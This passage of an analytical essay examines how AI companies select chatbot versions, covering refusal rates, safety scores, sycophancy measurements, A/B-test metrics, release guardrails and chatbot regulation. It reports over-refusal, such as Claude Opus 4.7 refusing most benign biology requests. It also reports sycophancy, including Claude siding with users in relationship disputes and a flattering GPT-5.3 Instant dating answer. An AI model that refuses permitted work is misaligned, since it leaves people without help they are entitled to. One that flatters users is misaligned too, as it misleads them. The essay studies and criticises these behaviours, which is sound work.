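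Refusal rates also don't count partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use requests, leaving out important elements and adding explicit caveats. If selection by user ratings replaced refusals with answers like these, the refusal rate would fall much more than protection against misuse would, unless the omitted parts were harmless.

### Claude's refusals across releases

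Weidener and colleagues also tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same requests. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused 32.9% and 33.3% of the benign requests, and version 4.7 refused 76.6%. By the majority of five attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. All three versions refused every dual-use request, the type that mattered most, so the change made Claude less useful to biologists without improving its score on those requests.

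Selection by user metrics should have favoured the opposite change, although requests to design proteins are probably too rare to affect those metrics much. The refusals may also come from outside the model. When Anthropic's models refused the 15 openly harmful requests, every refusal was a content-filter response, and in the main test 99.8% of their refusals cited safety policy. A company can tighten a separate filter for policy reasons regardless of which version of the model its users prefer.

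Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A user's chance of a refusal therefore depends partly on which product Anthropic lets them use.

These safeguards have made some refusals much more common. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the system passed about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, to an older Claude model.

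In other areas, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing or bias. It also reported some worse responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, which it largely dealt with by changing the system prompt in its app. Anthropic said the filters on the later Fable 5.1 blocked fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's had at launch, but that it had deliberately kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity. So within a few months, some of Claude's refusals had become more common and others less common.

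A refusal rate can also change because a model gets better at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. If so, a fall in its total refusals would reflect better handling of both kinds of request. The Opus 4.7 result shows that a new version can also be worse at making this distinction than the one it replaces.

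### GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI openly set out to reduce refusals and caveats when it replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. Whether the change also removed useful protection needs checking.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives the share of answers from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant that complied with OpenAI's content policies in difficult conversations modelled on real use. Two months later, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave new scores for both models. The table compares the two models in each card.

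| Subject (higher is safer) | March: 5.2 → 5.3 | May: 5.2 → 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.6% → 86.6% | 94.0% → 85.7% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% → 89.5% | 93.6% → 88.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 96.5% → 92.6% | 95.9% → 92.5% |
| Graphic violence | 85.2% → 78.1% | 76.6% → 86.7% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 83.2% → 92.1% | 94.7% → 92.7% |
| Hate | 85.1% → 86.8% | 85.2% → 90.4% |
| Extremism | 97.9% → 98.1% | 98.1% → 100% |

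(The May test of hate also covered harassment.)

The March and May cards both show GPT-5.3 Instant doing worse than its predecessor on sexual content, self-harm and violent wrongdoing, though OpenAI said in March that the fall on violent wrongdoing had low statistical significance. On graphic violence, the March card shows a 7-point fall, but the May card shows a 10-point rise. On nonviolent wrongdoing, the March card shows a 9-point rise and the May card a 2-point fall.

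The scores of older models also changed. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 65.6% on nonviolent wrongdoing in March and 90.7% in May. OpenAI explains that the tests vary and that it tests the latest versions of older models, so the same name can refer to different versions. GPT-5.3 Instant probably changed after its release. Its average answer on HealthBench, a test made of realistic health conversations, shrank from 2,140 to 1,724 characters between the two cards, while GPT-5.2 Instant's stayed about the same length. Comparing one model's March score with the next model's May score could easily suggest a trend that neither card supports.

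The decline on sexual content is the most persistent. It continued in GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 80.6%, a statistically significant drop from GPT-5.3 Instant's 85.7%. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5.3 Instant did not support adult content, which counts against a more permissive policy as the explanation. The test scores leave out a separate OpenAI safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, so people using ChatGPT may have seen less of a change.

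Training meant to reduce over-refusals could also have caused the decline, by making the model answer some prohibited requests as well as more harmless ones. Users' preferences could have contributed, since people who ask for sexual content presumably like to receive it. Separating these causes would require OpenAI to publish the scores of the candidates it rejected.

OpenAI compared its offline self-harm results for GPT-5.3 Instant with live use. During its online experiments, it checked for harm as well as measuring what users liked, and it saw no increase in undesirable responses. But it published no figures, and measuring responses this rare requires either a very large sample or a good detector. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating why the offline and online results differed.

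Neither the launch announcement nor the system card gives an over-refusal rate, so there is no public figure for the main improvement OpenAI announced. The health results are more informative about caveats. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 4.0 points higher than GPT-5.2 Instant at hedging when uncertainty was unavoidable, and 4.4 points higher at asking for important missing information. A model can evidently drop needless caveats and still improve at expressing real uncertainty.

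It did worse in possible emergencies, scoring 10.1 points lower on criteria mainly about when to ask for more information before referring someone for care. Its overall HealthBench score, an average over all 5,000 conversations, fell only from 55.4% to 54.1%.

The card has no score for sycophancy either. That omission may matter, judging by an example in OpenAI's launch announcement in which a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant first assures them that they are not broken, a line OpenAI wanted to remove, then suggests that they may be choosing emotionally unavailable people or dating in too narrow a circle. GPT-5.3 Instant drops the reassurance, blames the city at length, and says that the dating scene is often harder for "high-quality people". OpenAI chose the example to illustrate tone, and one pair of answers can't show how the model behaves in general.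 Still, the newer answer is less preachy and also less likely to make the user reconsider their own choices.

### Sycophancy in personal advice

Measurements of sycophancy show no steady decline in pushback. On xAI's test, Grok 4.1 was much more sycophantic than Grok 4, but Grok 4.20 was less sycophantic than either. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. Because pushback can be excessive, a lower sycophancy score isn't always better for the user.

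The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI grader judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

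Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A typical failure was agreeing that a user's partner was at fault after hearing only the user's side. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. In the other subjects combined, the rate was about 7%.

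Anthropic points out that users challenged Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users challenged it and 9% of the rest. But the extra challenges explain very little of the gap between 25% and 7%. If a challenge raises the rate of sycophancy by 9 points, challenges in an extra 6% of conversations add only about half a point. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as Claude hearing one side of an emotional story.

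Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. It wrote artificial conversations in which users pressed Claude for agreement about their relationships, and had Claude write two answers to each. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's constitution, so the reward came from written principles instead of users' approval. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects. Opus 4.7 also refused far more biology requests, so on both measures it moved away from what users tend to reward.

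The test used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue from the earlier version's words as if they were its own, which makes it harder to stop being sycophantic. But choosing conversations where older models had failed can make a new one look better than it is, because some of those failures happened by chance and would not recur. Anthropic says that so much changes between versions that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Anthropic also measured its own models and used its own model as the grader.

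Making Claude disagree more about relationships probably lowered Anthropic's user metrics very little. About 6% of conversations ask for personal guidance, 12% of those concern relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of the relationship conversations. If that rate halved in ordinary use as it did in the test, Claude would behave differently in about one conversation in 1,100. Even if all of those users went from approving to disapproving, the average approval rate would fall by only 0.09 percentage points. A company would therefore be unlikely to reject such a change because of an A/B test, but the test would also give it no reason to make the change.

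## Company rules and regulation meant to protect these behaviours

A/B tests rarely give a company a reason to keep a correction or refusal that users dislike, so the company has to protect these behaviours in another part of the release decision. It can choose a better metric, add tests that every candidate version must pass, follow users for longer, or let experienced staff stop a launch. Website companies faced a similar problem long before chatbots and have used versions of these methods for years.

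### The fault that improved Bing's metrics

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once ran an A/B test in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Those users each made over 10% more queries, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people had to search again because the first results were useless, and clicked on more ads because the ads looked better beside bad results. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the faulty version was a great success when judged by queries and revenue.

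The researchers dealt with this by splitting the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

Total queries equal the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The company sets the number of users when it designs the test, so that number can't show which version is better. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. Suppose someone has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. If poor results push queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the person later gets fed up and has only 9 sessions, the total falls to 19.8, but a short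 test would end before that happened.

Kohavi and colleagues use the term "overall evaluation criterion" for the measure a company uses to decide launches. They warn against any criterion on which a team can easily improve its score by doing something clearly wrong for the business. Messages per conversation fails this test for a chatbot because a needless refusal can make people ask again, which adds messages. Thumbs-up ratings also fail, because a chatbot can earn more of them by agreeing with everyone.

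Sessions per user is similar to the rate of return visits, which OpenAI treats as a sign of usefulness. It suits a search engine because people can usually tell whether they found what they were looking for. It works much less well when users like a change that makes the product worse, as they seem to have done with HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

A company can also combine several measures. In their book on A/B testing, Kohavi, Tang and Xu point out that a site judged by revenue alone could end up filled with ads, so Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience. A chatbot company could weigh approval against how often a candidate version corrects mistakes, though someone would still have to decide how much approval to trade for each correction.

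### Guardrails and blocking tests

A guardrail metric avoids the need to decide how much of one metric to trade for another, because a candidate only has to avoid making the guardrail significantly worse. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev and colleagues, 2017) reports that MSN and Bing use page load time in this way. A launch-blocking evaluation is stricter, since failing it stops the release regardless of the other results. Meta's proposal to block candidates that would lose heart reactions works the same way, but to protect user approval.

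The usual guardrails for websites could even make a chatbot less safe, since a strict limit on delay might block a safety check that slows replies.

A guardrail's strictness also depends on whether the company has to show that a candidate is worse or the candidate's developers have to show that it isn't. Suppose the current version corrects 60% of mistaken users, and the company tests each version on 500 prompts. A rule that blocks only statistically significant drops, at a one-sided 5% threshold, would block a candidate only if the measured drop exceeded about 5 points. A candidate whose true rate is 3 points lower would pass about three times in four. If the company instead required evidence that the loss is smaller than 3 points, the same candidate would pass only 5% of the time, but one with no loss at all would fail about three times in four. This stricter rule is only practical with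 a large test. With 5,000 prompts per version, the candidate with no loss would pass about 92% of the time.

Adding guardrails also creates false alarms. If a company has 20 independent guardrails and each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless candidates, a harmless candidate has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Staff will then have good reasons to make exceptions and may get used to making them.

A guardrail protects only what it measures, as the release of HH showed. In January 2026, OpenAI made a much smaller mistake while shortening the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to its release notes, the update also reduced the "Extended" setting, which users had chosen because they wanted the model to think for longer. OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February.

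### Following users for longer

Some harm builds up over many releases or appears only after months. A company can look for it by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group on an old version while everyone else gets the updates. Suppose twenty updates each lower six-month retention by 0.05 percentage points, starting from about 50%. Detecting one of these drops would require about 16 million users per group, while detecting the total drop of 1 point would require about 39,000 per group.

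A holdout is expensive because the company has to keep running the old model, and some users miss real improvements. It also reveals only harms that affect the chosen measure. If the new version flatters people and they keep returning to it, retention could be lower in the holdout group than among other users. The company would need to ask both groups other questions, such as whether they regret decisions they made on the chatbot's advice. OpenAI's May 2025 account of its release process describes A/B tests with a small number of users but doesn't mention a holdout.

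Running a test for longer may help less than expected. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the margin of error did not shrink as the experiment went on, even though more users joined. They also warn against reading much into the first few days, when an effect often seems to grow steadily even though users aren't coming to like the change more. A company that wants to know whether people tire of a flattering chatbot should therefore start with a large enough group and decide in advance when it will check the results.

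### Giving testers a veto

The argument for expert judgement rests mainly on HH, where some of OpenAI's testers felt something was off and turned out to be right. One case can't show how often testers are wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 8 of those 10 but also to 18 of the 90 good ones. A company that blocked every update they objected to would block more than two good updates for each harmful one. It would lose much less by delaying those 26 updates for a more specific test. For HH, a test for sycophancy might have settled the question.

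OpenAI's testers were judging whether the model behaved as the company wanted, which an A/B test of user approval can't measure. Experience at Microsoft gives some reason to distrust experts on a different question, how users will respond. Only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the metrics they were meant to improve, so even the people who build a product are poor at predicting this.

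### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In May 2025 OpenAI committed to explicitly approving the model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, and OpenAI promised to block releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its release. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and explain the known limitations of each update.

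OpenAI has added tests for some of the worst results of sycophancy. In October 2025 it published new evaluations of how GPT-5 handled emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) and mental health (signs of delusion, psychosis or mania). It made both part of its safety review before release with GPT-5.1, according to that model's system card. By August 2026 OpenAI was running its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and had added its first tests specifically for users under 18. A chatbot could still pass these tests while regularly taking the user's side against a partner or colleague.

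It is harder to tell whether poor results now stop launches, because outsiders rarely hear about the candidates a company rejects. OpenAI did release GPT-5.3 Instant despite its lower self-harm score. As with HH, it gave live results more weight than a warning from another source. This time it checked those results for harm as well as approval, which is an improvement, but it published neither the live figures nor a sycophancy score.

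The record on communication is also mixed. OpenAI's release notes now announce even small changes, such as a new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026. But the notes on that change and on later updates to the Instant models describe improvements in tone and style and list no known weaknesses in behaviour. By contrast, a June 2025 note about ChatGPT's voice mode warned users about stray sounds and changes in pitch. GPT-5.3 Instant's system card did report its lower safety scores, but readers had to know to look there.

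OpenAI also sets the standards by which it judges itself. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes for sycophancy and had not arranged independent verification. The brief also noted that, ten days before it finished rolling out HH, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before release under its Preparedness Framework. That framework deals with severe risks, so keeping the category might not have caught a flattering chatbot, but the removal shows how easily a company can drop a check it imposed on itself. In November, a second commentary by Georgetown Law (2025) proposed publishing who authorised each deployment. A public record of exceptions would help outsiders distinguish a sensible response to a false alarm from a gradual lowering of standards.

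### Written aims

OpenAI and Anthropic both instruct their models, in published documents, not to flatter people. OpenAI's Model Spec already included this instruction when the company released HH, so a written aim isn't enough without a test and someone willing to act on the result. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance to the spec that discourages the model from isolating users or encouraging emotional reliance, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

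Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not be sycophantic or try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. It allows for people returning to Claude often, as they might to a trusted friend, provided they do so because it helps them and not out of compulsion. OpenAI defends return visits on similar grounds. Both companies therefore agree that the reason for a visit matters, but retention figures don't measure it. The constitution describes how Claude should behave and doesn't set out how Anthropic should weigh user metrics when choosing a version. It can still influence that choice indirectly, as when Anthropic used it to grade answers about relationships before releasing Opus 4.7.

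Even a sensible aim can be hard to turn into a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* reports that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to make the model adapt when users push back or clarify, "instead of repeating its original approach". Adapting is an improvement if the user has explained what they meant, but sycophancy if they are repeating a mistake more forcefully. A test that counts how often the model changes its answer would not distinguish these cases, so the test needs conversations of both kinds.

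### Protecting safety without protecting every refusal

A badly chosen guardrail can preserve behaviour that nobody needs. If a company forbade any fall in its chatbot's refusal rate, it would have to reject a version that stopped refusing harmless requests, and developers could meet the rule by making the chatbot refuse more of them.

A guardrail on the number of refusals could have blocked a change that made GPT-5 safer and more helpful. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which means keeping the answer within safe limits, whereas older models would decide only whether to comply or refuse. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5 reports better safety than a model trained to refuse, particularly on requests that could serve good or bad ends. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was much more helpful. OpenAI found this both in controlled experiments and when it compared GPT-5's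 reasoning model with the older o3, so the gain isn't simply due to GPT-5 being newer.

The same applies to caveats and pushback. Requiring a disclaimer in every medical answer would bring back many disclaimers that only tell users they are talking to an AI. Rewarding all disagreement would produce a chatbot that argues with people who are right. A useful test has to include cases where the chatbot should answer without a caveat or agree, and count it as a failure when the chatbot doesn't.

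### The attorneys general's letter and the FTC

On 9 December 2025, a group of US attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) reports 42 signatories. The attorneys general linked such outputs to deaths, domestic violence and hospital admissions for psychosis, and asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026.

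Several of these changes concern how companies choose what to release. The attorneys general wanted companies to test for harmful sycophancy and publish the results before launch, let independent researchers examine models and publish without the company's approval, and make named executives responsible for releases. One demand, to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", has the same wording as a proposal in Georgetown Law's November commentary.

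That demand would do less than it appears to, because a company can select for approval without anyone mentioning revenue. As far as is known, OpenAI chose HH because users liked it. Another demand addresses the problem more directly by tying the performance reviews of staff and leaders to safety outcomes "instead of just user growth or revenue". A manager judged only on daily users, like those given a growth target in OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo, has a personal reason to prefer whichever version brings people back.

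Two other parts of the letter are weaker. It calls for permanent on-screen warnings, but in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. The letter also defines a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead, which would include an ordinary mistake about a date. A company could pass a test based on that definition by making its chatbot more accurate about facts, even if the chatbot remained just as sycophantic about personal matters.

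Gizmodo points out that joint letters like this have no legal force, though they can strengthen a later lawsuit by proving that a company had been warned. The attorneys general said that failing to add safeguards might break existing state laws on defective products and unfair or deceptive practices.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, with a focus on children. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. Tech Policy Press reports that the FTC also asked how they measure, test and monitor for negative effects. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific enforcement purpose. The answers could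 include internal comparisons between candidate chatbot versions, which outsiders lack.

A separate FTC investigation, reported in September 2026 by CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), may go further. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the agency is looking at possible unfair or deceptive acts, and such investigations can end in civil penalties. The FTC had not said which conduct it was examining, so there is no sign yet that the investigation concerns how the companies choose chatbot versions.

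### Laws on engagement

By December 2026 many US states had laws on chatbots, but few dealt with engagement directly. The table compares three of them with China's national rules.

| Law | When it applies | Main protection relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot isn't human, crisis protocols, breaks for minors |
| China's interim measures | Since 15 July 2026 | Ban on excessively catering to users and inducing dependence |
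| Connecticut SB 5 | Most demanding companion duties from 2027 | For minors, bans on putting validation above accuracy and on some ways of increasing engagement |
| Washington HB 2225 | From 1 January 2027 | For minors, limits on manipulative engagement techniques |

The California law summarised in Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) does little about ordinary sycophancy. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* classes it as protecting minors from extreme harms, not from manipulative features. California added further laws in September 2026, including limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A time limit reduces how much a child hears from a sycophantic chatbot but does not make the chatbot more likely to disagree.

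China's rules come closest to a ban on sycophancy that is already in force. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms the starting date, and Just Security notes that the design requirements protect users of all ages. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. In that translation, it is unclear whether excessive catering alone breaks the rule or whether it must also damage users' relationships.

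Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This gives regulators a chance to examine a major update. But the rules cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and they exempt question-answering tools and work assistants. The maximum fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), would do little to deter a big company, although regulators can also order it to stop providing the service.

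Connecticut's law bans putting validation of a minor's beliefs or desires above factual accuracy or the minor's safety (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). It also bans rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals to keep them using a companion chatbot for longer. A broader clause forbids optimising engagement in any way that disregards these safeguards. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* warns that the law leaves terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" undefined, so companies may struggle to tell what it forbids. According to PPC Land, the law's core provisions took effect on 1 October 2026, while the hardest duties for companion operators start in January or October 2027.

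Washington State's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion chatbot. IAPP's examples are imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service or productivity (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026).

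Most such laws restrict what a chatbot does and leave companies free to choose between versions. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists typical limits on engagement, such as bans on urging users to stay, discouraging breaks or rewarding long conversations. A company could obey all of these and still release the version with the highest retention, even if that version retained more users by correcting adults less often. Connecticut's broader clause might forbid this where the users are minors and the company ignored the safeguards, but a court would first have to decide whether choosing a version by its retention counts as optimising engagement.
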